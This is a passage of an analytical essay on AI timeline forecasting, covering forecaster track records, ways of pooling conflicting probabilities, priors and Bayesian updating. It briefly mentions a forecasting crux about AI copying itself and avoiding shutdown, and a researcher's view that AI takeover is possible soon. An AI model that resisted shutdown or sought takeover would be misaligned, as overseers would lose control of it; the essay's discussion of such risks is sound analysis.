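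Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027, which gave him a log score of 2.7. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, became one of the few people to predict the breakthrough. Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

LEAP's experts seem to have done much better, but a distant deadline can make a forecast look good even when the forecaster had the timing badly wrong. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or give substantial help in solving one, by 2040. AI did so in less than a year, which gives the forecast a Brier score of 0.16. But the deadline was 15 years away. If the experts thought a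 solution equally likely in each year that the problems remained open, their 60% implied only about a 6% chance in the first year.

### How *AI 2027* has done

*AI 2027* gives numbers and dates for its scenario, so it is unusually easy to check. Its self-assessment measures the pace of events, where 100% means they are on schedule. For example, the scenario had a leading AI company's valuation rise from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October, taking six months instead of two, so on that measure events moved at about a third of the scenario's pace.

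In February, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given 75%, because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to 70–90%. Part of the increase may come from dropping some older predictions, including benchmark scores for mid-2025 that AI had failed to reach.

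The scenario had AI's score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. It also had AI speeding up AI research too early, mainly because the forecasters had overestimated how much AI was already helping when they wrote it. One of them, replying to a critic at Second Thoughts, said they had changed their minds more about the level of that help than about its growth. Public concern about AI grew far less than they expected. The scenario also had China merging its leading AI projects in 2026, which had not happened by August.

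Revenue, however, exceeded the scenario's forecast. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. METR then estimated that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress. Based on that estimate, Lifland and colleagues concluded in November that reality was five months ahead of the scenario on that measure. Their August model had implied that so large a speedup was very unlikely, so the same small group had forecast progress that was too fast for 2025 and then too slow for the autumn of 2026.

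Progress slower than the scenario did not necessarily mean the forecast was wrong. The scenario described its authors' most likely year, and their median forecasts were later. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of them, suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. On that reading, there was about an 80% chance that events would go more slowly, so progress at three-quarters of the scenario's speed is not surprising.

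The article also cites an older success, *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Four years later, a reader who missed the date could have taken it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the period. This praise comes from a colleague, and readers remember such a story because it turned out well. Still, few detailed AI forecasts have held up that long.

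### Predictions that were too fast

Todd found that company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, and only slightly. Anyone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well".

Some of the best-known predictions did worse. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of them and had graded five by September, four of them as failures. Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better within five years. The one success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win olympiad gold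 by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

One success in five is a poor record, but the ledger deliberately collects the most prominent predictions, so it is weak evidence about forecasters in general. The verdicts also depend on how each claim is worded. Hinton talked about how well machines would read scans, but the ledger's test is whether hospitals needed fewer radiologists. The number of radiologists in the United States grew by about 17% between 2014 and 2023. Hinton was clearly wrong that people should stop training them, but the growth in their number doesn't show how well machines read scans. Narayanan and Kapoor draw the same distinction between what a technology can do and what people do with it.

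Predictions of human-level AI have a longer history of being too early. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published a study of such predictions made since the mid-twentieth century. Their comparison of experts with non-experts later turned out to rest on a spreadsheet error. They also found that predicted dates tended to fall 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Any forecast in that range made before 2000 has now passed its date without coming true.

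### What this means for a ten-year forecast

Experts and superforecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI would progress in the short run, which is a reason not to dismiss early dates merely because experts find them implausible. But nearly all the evidence covers one to three years, so it doesn't establish that ten years is too long. The failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's study are among the few tests over decades, and they were too early.

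The errors also count as fewer independent tests than they seem to. If the tournament's four AI results had been independent, each with the superforecasters' average probability of 9.7%, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 11,000. That would be devastating for their judgment. But suppose a superforecaster saw a 10% chance that AI progress in general would speed up, and thought each result 70% likely if it did and 3% likely if it didn't. Each result would still have a 9.7% chance (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.03). The chance of all four would be

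0.1 × 0.7⁴ + 0.9 × 0.03⁴ = 2.4%

or about 1 in 40. On that view the superforecaster made one mistake, about the speed-up, and it showed up four times. Many of the later misses have a similar shared cause. AI companies learned to train models on problems with checkable answers, and scores in mathematics and coding rose together.

Most of the wrong forecasts were about benchmarks, which are only loosely connected to surpassing the smartest humans. Hong found that the two models leading Epoch's capabilities index still fell short on Epoch's real office work. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, a task in METR's November update. A forecaster whose FrontierMath prediction was far too low could still be right that judgment will take AI another ten or twenty years.

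Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and there hasn't been one. They deserve only modest credit, because predicting little change over a year or two is usually safe, as the simple rules in the 2022 tournament showed, though the same prediction over ten years is much riskier.

The people with the best short-range records don't agree about the long run. Someone can forecast benchmarks correctly and still be wrong about how much they matter. In the tournament, short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about risks by 2100. Epoch AI found that AI Digest's respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmarks about as well as those who expected it sooner, or very slightly better.

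Long-range forecasts have also changed a lot, with no outcome yet to test them against. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* notes that the Metaculus date for general AI fell from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. In February 2026 it was again 2033, after three years in which AI had repeatedly beaten short-range forecasts. Either the forecasters had already allowed for rapid progress, or they didn't think benchmarks were very useful for predicting the date.

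More questions from the 2022 tournament fall due in 2030, which will test somewhat longer-range forecasts. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts will do better, with a log score of 2.4 against the superforecasters' 4.6. If he doesn't, both groups will score close to zero, with the superforecasters slightly ahead.

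## How should conflicting forecasts be combined?

Forecasters' track records don't help much in deciding whose forecast for 2036 to trust, so anyone who wants a single probability has to combine conflicting forecasts. Suppose three people put the chance that AI will surpass the smartest humans by the end of 2036 at 90%, 40% and 2%. Three common methods of combining these estimates give 44%, 40% and 33%.

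Merging forecasts makes sense only if they are all about the same event. The survey groups compared earlier gave chances for 2036 that ranged from about 10% to about two-thirds, and merging them with the same three methods gives figures between 33% and 37%. But some groups were forecasting machines that can do every job and others were forecasting machines that can pass a hard Turing test, so the merged figures aren't the probability of either event, however closely they agree.

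### Three ways to merge probabilities

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, here (90 + 40 + 2) ÷ 3, or 44%. The median is the middle answer, 40%.

The geometric mean of odds takes more work. As odds, 90% becomes 9 (0.9 ÷ 0.1), 40% becomes 0.667 and 2% becomes 0.0204. With three forecasters, the merged odds are the cube root of the product:

(9 × 0.667 × 0.0204)^(1/3) = 0.497

Converting back to a probability gives 0.497 ÷ 1.497, or 33%. Researchers also call this method logarithmic pooling, because it averages the logarithms of the odds. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it as a way to take experts seriously when they give an outcome a very low probability. The table shows how the combined forecast changes if the sceptic becomes more confident and the other two keep their forecasts the same.

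| Sceptic's answer | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 44% | 40% | 33% |
| 0.2% | 43% | 40% | 19% |
| 0.02% | 43% | 40% | 10% |
| 0% | 43% | 40% | 0% |

The arithmetic mean is easiest to defend when one forecaster has the right model and nobody knows which. If the 90% forecast is based on the assumption that current methods are enough, and the 2% forecast on the assumption that they aren't, the overall chance is an average of the two, weighted by how plausible each assumption is. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean partly for this reason.

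The same essay shows that the geometric mean of odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose three forecasters divide their probability between arrival by 2036, arrival from 2037 to 2060, and anything later. Each gives 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives every period 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%, even though the three periods cover every possibility. Rescaling the figures to 100% fixes the total, but it raises the chance of arrival by 2036 merely because the forecasters were also asked about later periods.

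Still, the arithmetic mean can be far off when one answer is careless. A reader of the essay imagines ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say 1 in 100 million and the tenth says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket well worth buying. The geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million. It does better here because the extreme answers are the well-informed ones, but a single overconfident sceptic could distort it just as badly in the other direction.

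The median suits a large group in which some people answer carelessly, because a single answer usually can't move it far. But it doesn't reflect how widely the forecasts differ. If the middle of three forecasts is 40%, the median is 40% whether the other two are 39% and 41% or 2% and 90%. The median is also unstable when a group splits into two camps. If 50 people say 5% and 50 say 90%, one more person's answer can set the median anywhere between those two figures.

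*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) connects these methods to the rules for scoring forecasts. Someone who picked one of the three forecasters at random would expect a Brier score of 0.44 if AI arrives by 2036 and 0.32 if it doesn't. Using the arithmetic mean lowers both scores by 0.13, and no other figure guarantees as large an improvement. Under the log score, the geometric mean of odds guarantees the largest improvement, which is 0.54 in both cases. The log score is sensitive to the difference between 1% and 0.01%, so someone who cares about that difference has a reason to use the geometric mean of odds.

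On past questions, the choice of method seems to matter less than combining forecasts at all. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, compared ways of combining sets of ten AI-made forecasts. The mean, the median and a mean that excluded the highest and lowest forecasts did about equally well, and all did much better than one forecast picked at random. Readers of *Average probabilities, not log odds* replied that medians and averaged log odds had beaten averaged probabilities on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions. But those questions mostly resolve within a few years, and nobody has comparable data for forecasts of AI decades ahead.

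### Why averaging years fails

A single very late forecast can distort an average of dates. If three people expect 2030, 2040 and 2500, the average is 2190, which probably none of them finds plausible. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, some of the researchers estimated how many years it would take for full automation of labour (FAOL) to have a 50% chance of happening. Their median answer was 70 years, but Adamczewski calculates that the mean was about 784,000 years.

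Averaging dates can mislead even when each date is sensible. Suppose one forecaster is sure that AI will arrive in 2030 and another is sure of 2050. The average is 2040, a year that both rule out. Averaging their probabilities instead gives a 50% chance that AI will arrive by 2036, which correctly leaves both dates open.

The median of the years isn't distorted by a few huge answers. It also gives the same curve as the median of the probabilities, because a cumulative curve never goes down.

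### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Grace and colleagues turned each researcher's three answers in the AI Impacts survey into a curve using a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers. Such a curve can match any two points but usually not three. Adamczewski found that when it couldn't match all three, the fitting procedure tended to match two and miss the 10% or the 90% point. For example, one researcher gave the milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which multiplied the odds by 777. He replaced these curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. The new curves represent the individual researchers better but hardly change the merged result, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable.

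Switching from the mean to the median changes much more. For the early years, most researchers give FAOL almost no chance, but a minority give it a high one, which raises the mean. For 2500, most are nearly certain it will have happened, and a doubtful minority lowers the mean. The median therefore starts lower than the mean and ends higher, which makes the combined forecast look more certain.

Adamczewski could not use the geometric mean of odds for his main result because too many researchers had answered 0% or 100%. At least half of those asked for the chance of FAOL within ten years said 0%, and a single 0% forces the merged probability to zero. When he experimented with replacing extreme answers with milder ones, the geometric mean of odds roughly matched the arithmetic mean if he raised every answer below about 10% to 10% and lowered every answer above about 90% to 90%. In effect, taking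 the arithmetic mean is much like counting a 1% answer as 10%.

He also merged the FAOL answers with those about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), giving each set equal weight, because the two questions describe nearly the same event. He checked 20 articles that cite the survey, and seven reported at least one of the dates. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, which is the earlier one, and none gave only the FAOL date.

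| Answers used | Merging method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

He recalculated the FAOL dates, so the middle one differs slightly from the published 2116. His combined curve reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either of the separate curves. Merging the two sets of answers by the old method couldn't have produced that, so it must come mainly from the switch to the median. He says his confidence that the median is an improvement is "very low", so the 2073 date is no more authoritative than 2047, although choosing it looks less like cherry-picking.

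He is much more confident that analysts should show how widely the researchers disagree. His combined curve gives a 20% chance by 2048, but the middle half of the individual answers for that year ranged from 1% to 60%. For 2103, the middle half ranged from 25% to 100%. Some of this spread comes from how the questions were worded, so it overstates how much the researchers' settled opinions differ.

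Earlier graphs of the survey showed a narrow band around the merged curve. That band measured how much the average might change if AI Impacts surveyed a different sample of researchers. With thousands of respondents, the average is quite precise, however much they disagree. A band wide enough to contain 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph.

### Doubt and disagreement

A merged curve does not show whether its width comes from each person's uncertainty or from disagreement between people. Suppose Ana expects AI to surpass the smartest humans in 2032 and Ben expects it in 2050, each with a standard deviation of 3 years. Carla and Dev both expect it in 2041, each with a standard deviation of about 9.5 years. Merging either pair gives the same average date and the same overall spread.

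Variance, the square of the standard deviation, separates the two sources:

total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

For Ana and Ben this is 9 + 81 = 90, and for Carla and Dev it is 90 + 0 = 90. Ana and Ben can't both be right, so finding out where their reasoning differs would be useful. Carla and Dev already agree, so only new evidence about AI will narrow their forecast. The combined forecasts also have different shapes, since 2041 is the most likely year for Carla and Dev but a very unlikely one for Ana and Ben.

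The same formula works for a single probability, where a person who gives a chance *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). For the answers of 90%, 40% and 2%, the total is

0.2464 = 0.1165 + 0.1299

so 53% of the uncertainty is disagreement. Three people who all answered 44% would have the same arithmetic mean and no disagreement at all.

### Do experts disagree about AI or about its effects?

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) extended this method to separate the pace of AI from its consequences. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average. Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the American economy overall and under each scenario. In the rapid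 scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks.

The table divides up the variance in the economists' forecasts of annual economic growth up to 2030.

| Source of the variance | Doubt within each economist | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| How fast AI progresses | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| What happens to growth at a given pace | 78.7% | 16.1% |

Most of the variance in the economists' forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between them. Nearly all of the disagreement is about what the economy would do at a given pace of AI progress. Karger and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 analysis by Cunningham, who thought that people disagreed about AI's future abilities but largely agreed about the economics. Disagreement also accounts for a larger share of the variance in forecasts for later years. In forecasts of how many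 Americans will be in the labour force, its share rises from about 12% for 2030 to about 40% for 2050.

The economists disagree about the pace of AI. The middle half of them gave the slow scenario probabilities from 17% to 60%. These differences hardly affect their growth forecasts because they expected AI to make only a modest difference to growth. Their median forecast was 3.3% a year in the rapid scenario and 2.5% overall. Suppose two economists give rapid progress a 10% and a 30% chance, and both expect growth of 3.4% with it and 2.4% without it. Their overall forecasts are 2.5% and 2.7%. If they expected rapid AI to triple growth, the same disagreement would put their overall forecasts much further apart.

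The three scenarios were also broad, so two economists who both imagined "rapid" progress could have had quite different AI systems in mind. Some disagreement about AI would then look like disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the effect was small, because participants' written explanations described the scenarios in similar ways.

They combined the forecasts in two ways. Their main results use the median of each percentile, which gives a good estimate of the typical view. To study disagreement, they averaged whole probability distributions, which preserves the differences between forecasters. They warn that this second method isn't necessarily the most accurate, because averaging well-calibrated forecasts can produce a badly calibrated one.

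### Whose forecast should count more?

Giving some forecasters more weight than others can change the combined forecast more than the choice of merging method does. With equal weights, the mean of 90%, 40% and 2% is 44%. With weights of 50%, 30% and 20% respectively, it rises to 57%, and with those weights reversed, it falls to 31%.

Past accuracy is the most obvious basis for weights. One rule starts with equal weights and multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability they gave to what happened. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to all four of the AI results discussed earlier. Applying the rule to each result in turn would give the experts more than 98% of the weight. But the four results probably reflect one shared surprise. Counting them as a single question, with each group's average probability, would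 give the experts 72% of the weight.

Even 72% may be too much for a forecast about 2036, since forecasters' accuracy over a year or two was almost unrelated to their long-range views. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that the field lacks resolved forecasts that could show who is well calibrated. A small adjustment for past accuracy seems reasonable, but not one that excludes half of the forecasters.

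Weighting by expertise works best when people can split a question into parts. Suppose AI researchers see a 50% chance that AI will do all computer work better than people by 2036, and robotics engineers see a 40% chance that robots will also do all physical work by then if AI reaches that point. Multiplying the two gives a 20% chance of both, and each group has estimated only what it knows about. Asking both groups for the final probability and averaging their answers would give the engineers' guesses about software as much weight as the researchers' estimates.

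Expertise is less helpful for choosing between experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* observes that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and have the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Agreeing on definitions doesn't remove the disagreement.

### When forecasters share their sources

Ten forecasts provide much less than ten times as much information as one if all the forecasters have read the same report. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that few of the people who quote AI timelines had worked out their own. If people then change their views because others seem to agree, they may all be relying on the same ten or so people without realising it, and become too confident.

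A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, their average is as reliable as that of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred people are worth about nine. With a correlation of 0.5 they are worth about two, and adding another thousand would barely help.

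Nobody has measured this correlation for long-range AI forecasts, but a reader can group forecasts by source. Suppose four people give 80% because they trust the same forecasting model, and a fifth gives 20% for unrelated reasons. The simple mean is 68%. Averaging the four first and then weighting the two sources equally gives 50%. If the four checked the model carefully and could have rejected it, 50% may give their forecasts too little weight, and a figure between 50% and 68% is probably fairer.

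Different forecasting methods can also look more independent than they are because they share sources. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats the move to earlier dates in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as stronger evidence because the methods are independent, but they are only partly independent. For instance, METR's time horizons are an input to the AI Futures Model, and LEAP's panellists also forecast them.

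When forecasters have separate evidence, the right combined forecast can be more extreme than any of theirs. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who both start at 50%, find independent evidence against a claim and move to 25%. Each expert's evidence moves the odds from even to 3 to 1 against the claim. Together, the evidence moves them to 9 to 1 against, so someone who knows both results should say 10%. If both experts had read the same evidence, the combined forecast would still be 25%.

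For this reason, statisticians often push an average towards 0% or 100%, which is called extremising. But *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) notes that teams of superforecasters often need little or no extremising, since they are knowledgeable and have already pooled what they know. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) finds that the more information experts share, the less their average should be extremised, and that sometimes it should be pushed the other way. People who forecast AI read much of the same material, so the case for extremising their average is weak.

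### When discussion doesn't produce agreement

Conflicting forecasts might not need to be combined if forecasters could resolve their disagreements by talking. In the *AIA Forecaster* tests, an AI supervisor that investigated the disagreements between forecasts did substantially better than a simple average. People seem to find resolving disagreements harder, at least on questions about the distant future.

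In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 22 participants with opposing views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, referred mainly through the effective altruism community and Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

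Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussion doesn't explain all of that fall, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk.

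The Institute considered several explanations for the disagreement. Misunderstanding was unlikely, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of it. Participants looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The Institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points on average.

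The disagreement was mostly about the longer run. Both groups thought AI would very likely exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But when the Institute asked for the year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, which sounds like the next milestone, the concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

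The two groups disagreed partly because their general outlooks differed. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, and started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Forecasting questions that resolve by 2030 are unlikely to settle which starting point is better.

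There were few participants, and the Institute chose them because they disagreed strongly, so people with milder differences might converge more. The debate also took place before most of the AI progress that later surprised forecasters.

When two groups are this far apart, the combined forecast depends largely on how they are merged. The arithmetic mean of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%. Choosing between them means deciding how much weight to give the sceptics' very low probability, which is much of what the participants had spent eight weeks arguing about. Reporting both groups' medians and the reasons for the gap would be more informative.

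## How uncertain should one forecast be, and when should it change?

Each individual forecast needs a range as well as a median. A forecast of 2036 with a range of two years is very different from a forecast of 2036 with a range of a century, and the same news should change them by different amounts.

### A starting point that ignores the technology

A forecaster can begin with a prior, an estimate made before looking at any details of how AI works. Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple one. If something has failed to happen in *n* tries, then

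P(it happens within the next *m* tries) = *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

AI became a research field in 1956, so researchers have worked for about 70 years without building an AI that surpasses the smartest humans. If each year counts as one try, the chance of success in the next ten years is 10 ÷ 81, or about 12%.

The rule treats every possible success rate as equally likely at the start, so it would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year of research, which is absurd. Tom Davidson replaced this assumption in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on what he called semi-informative priors. He compared AGI with other ambitious research goals, such as famous mathematical conjectures, and settled on a chance of about 1 in 300 for the first year. By itself, that change would cut today's ten-year figure to under 3%. But Davidson also tried measuring attempts by research effort or computing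 power instead of years. Both have grown quickly, so many of the field's attempts are recent and many more will come soon, which raises the estimate. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

The starting year matters too. Someone who thinks the serious attempt began in 2012, when neural networks started to win image recognition contests, has only 14 years of failure to count. The table shows how strongly the evidence about AI would have to favour arrival by 2036 to raise each prior to 55%.

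| Prior | Chance by the end of 2036 | Strength of evidence needed to reach 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 300 in the first year, counting years since 1956 | 2.6% | 45 to 1 |
| Davidson's central estimate in 2021 | 8% | 14 to 1 |
| Laplace's rule, counting from 1956 | 12% | 9 to 1 |
| Laplace's rule, counting from 2012 | 40% | 2 to 1 |

In the third row, for example, the forecaster must think that everything known about AI is nine times as likely if AI will surpass the smartest humans by 2036 as if it won't. That seems defensible after this year's results in mathematics, though a sceptic could reasonably say three times. A factor of 45 is harder to defend. The priors differ too much to settle the date, but a forecaster who starts from one has to say how far the evidence moves the forecast.

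### Allowing for a wrong model

Trends and models supply most of that evidence, and they can be wrong in ways that their own error bars don't cover. The usual remedy is to mix the model's forecast with a vaguer one. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance of arrival by 2036, and its user sees a 25% chance that the model is badly mistaken. If the user would then fall back on the 12% from Laplace's rule, the overall forecast is

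0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 12% = 71%

Brendan Halstead made a similar adjustment intuitively when he lowered the AI Futures Model's chances of an Automated Coder to 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. He would get roughly the same figures by giving the model 80% weight and giving the other 20% to a much slower forecast, with a 20% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2035. A 20% weight is a fairly modest allowance for error in a model of something that has never happened.

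Forecasters tend to assume that whatever they have overlooked will cause delay. Halstead expected "unknown unknowns" to move his median later, even though he knew of evidence for an earlier date. That evidence included preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Eli Lifland made a similar adjustment, but a smaller one than for his group's previous forecasting model, because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly. Less than three months later, METR's study of Anthropic suggested that the new model had erred badly in the opposite direction.

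Doubt about a model of AI progress should make the early years more likely as well as the late ones, unless the model already makes the early years very likely, because the model can omit things that speed progress up as easily as things that slow it down. Large projects usually run late, though, so it isn't foolish to assume that doubt means a later date.

### Why the late tail is longer

A forecast's range should still extend further on the late side than on the early side, mainly because overestimating the speed of progress shifts the date more than underestimating it by the same factor. If AI would surpass the smartest humans in ten years at the expected speed, progress at twice that speed would save five years, while progress at half that speed would add ten. Progress at four times the expected speed would save seven and a half years, while progress at a quarter of it would add thirty.

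Slow progress also tends to get slower, as spending on chips and researchers grows more slowly. Progress could even stall for generations if current methods stop working and nobody finds better ones.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for this in January 2026. Kokotajlo's 10th to 90th percentile range for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165. Kokotajlo's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) was then December 2030. Even if his median for superintelligence were five years later, his range would extend more than fifteen times as far after that median as before it.

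The exact year 2195 means little, because nobody has a detailed view of AI research in the 22nd century. It mostly reflects a 10% chance that progress stalls for a very long time or never reaches superintelligence. Even with such a wide range, the forecast makes a bold claim, because it gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, which most of the experts surveyed would reject.

A forecaster at the AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data should, on average, reduce the uncertainty, "or else we're messing something up". But if the data made the milestone look further away, the forecast could become wider, because more of the probability would move into the long tail.

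### When "always ten years away" makes sense

People often mock forecasts of AI for staying the same distance away. Whether that is fair depends on why the forecaster chose the distance. Take someone who thinks AI is equally likely to surpass the smartest humans in any given year, if it hasn't done so before. This yearly chance is called the hazard rate, and a 50% chance within ten years requires a rate of

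1 − 0.5^(1/10) = 6.7%

Suppose AI has a constant 6.7% chance each year of surpassing the smartest humans, if it has not already done so. The median forecast is then ten years away, with a 29% chance within five years and a 75% chance within twenty. If three years pass, AI has not surpassed the smartest humans, and nothing else has changed, the yearly chance is still 6.7% and the median is again ten years away. A forecaster could in principle repeat "ten years" for decades without making a mistake.

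A forecaster who says "ten years" every year must lower the probability for a fixed date. At the end of 2026, this forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2036. At the end of 2029, with seven years left, the figure should be 38%. Keeping it at 50% would contradict the forecast that arrival is still ten years away.

A constant hazard rate also requires the forecaster to be sure of the rate, and few people should be. Suppose someone gives equal weight to a median wait of ten years and one of a hundred. After thirty years without success, the weight on the ten-year median should fall from 50% to 13%, because so long a wait is much less likely under it. The chance of arrival in the following ten years then falls from 28% to 12%. A forecaster who kept repeating "ten years" would be failing to learn from the wait. If researchers had forecast a ten-year median in 1956 and repeated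 it ever since, at a constant rate, the chance of waiting this long would have been only 0.8%. For a repeated 20-year median, close to the pattern that Armstrong and Sotala found in old predictions, the chance is about 9%, which is low but plausible.

Forecasts based on trends are different, because the expected wait should shrink as the trend continues. If someone in 2026 expects 2036 because a measure of AI ability will reach some target that year, and the measure grows on schedule until 2029, the wait should then be seven years. Still saying ten would mean ignoring the trend the forecast relies on. They could justify ten only if the trend had slowed or they now thought the target was too low, and they should be able to say which.

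### How far to move on new evidence

Bayes' rule determines how much new evidence should change a forecast. The forecaster multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by how much more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it's false. If a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be on a fast or a slow trend, then sees data six times as likely on the fast one, the odds of the fast trend go from 1:1 to 6:1, and its probability rises from 50% to 86%.

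Say AI has an 80% chance of surpassing the smartest humans by 2036 on the fast trend and 30% on the slow one. The forecast was

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%

and it becomes

0.86 × 80% + 0.14 × 30% = 73%

Evidence for the fast trend, however strong, can't by itself raise the forecast above 80%. To go higher, the forecaster would need evidence about whatever might stop AI from surpassing the smartest humans even on the fast trend, such as a lack of data on expert judgment outside AI research.

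The factor of six is hard to estimate reliably, as METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed illustrates. Suppose progress would run at twice the old speed on the fast trend and at the old speed on the slow one, and that the measurement has a standard error of 0.53. A measured speedup of 2 is then six times as likely on the fast trend as on the slow one. But Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. That result is slightly less likely on the fast trend, and would lower the forecast from 55% to about 51%. The same study could therefore justify a large change in the forecast or almost none, depending on which models it counts. METR also reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

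Evidence should hardly change a forecast if it would have turned up anyway. The 12-fold speed-up in Anthropic's staff polls may be an example, because people might report a large speed-up even if the true one was moderate. Tadepalli suspects that asking for a multiple encourages high answers, and bets that the same people would not say they were 1,100% more productive, although the two figures are equivalent. AI helped him write a review of METR's report in eight hours instead of a working week, and he might have reported a fivefold speed-up if asked, although most of his work had not changed nearly as much.

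A forecaster can also move too far by counting the same evidence twice. After METR's report came out in November, several well-known people announced earlier dates. Mowshowitz lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Someone who updated on the report and then again on each announcement would multiply by the same factor several times. In the example above, using the factor of six twice would raise the probability of the fast trend to 97%.

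Mowshowitz complains that people updated too late: "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago." If a forecaster expects next month's news to raise their probability for 2036, they should raise it now, because a forecast should already reflect what the forecaster expects to learn. Moves in both directions over the years are therefore a good sign, while a long run of moves in one direction suggests that the forecaster keeps reacting too little.

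### How two forecasters changed their minds

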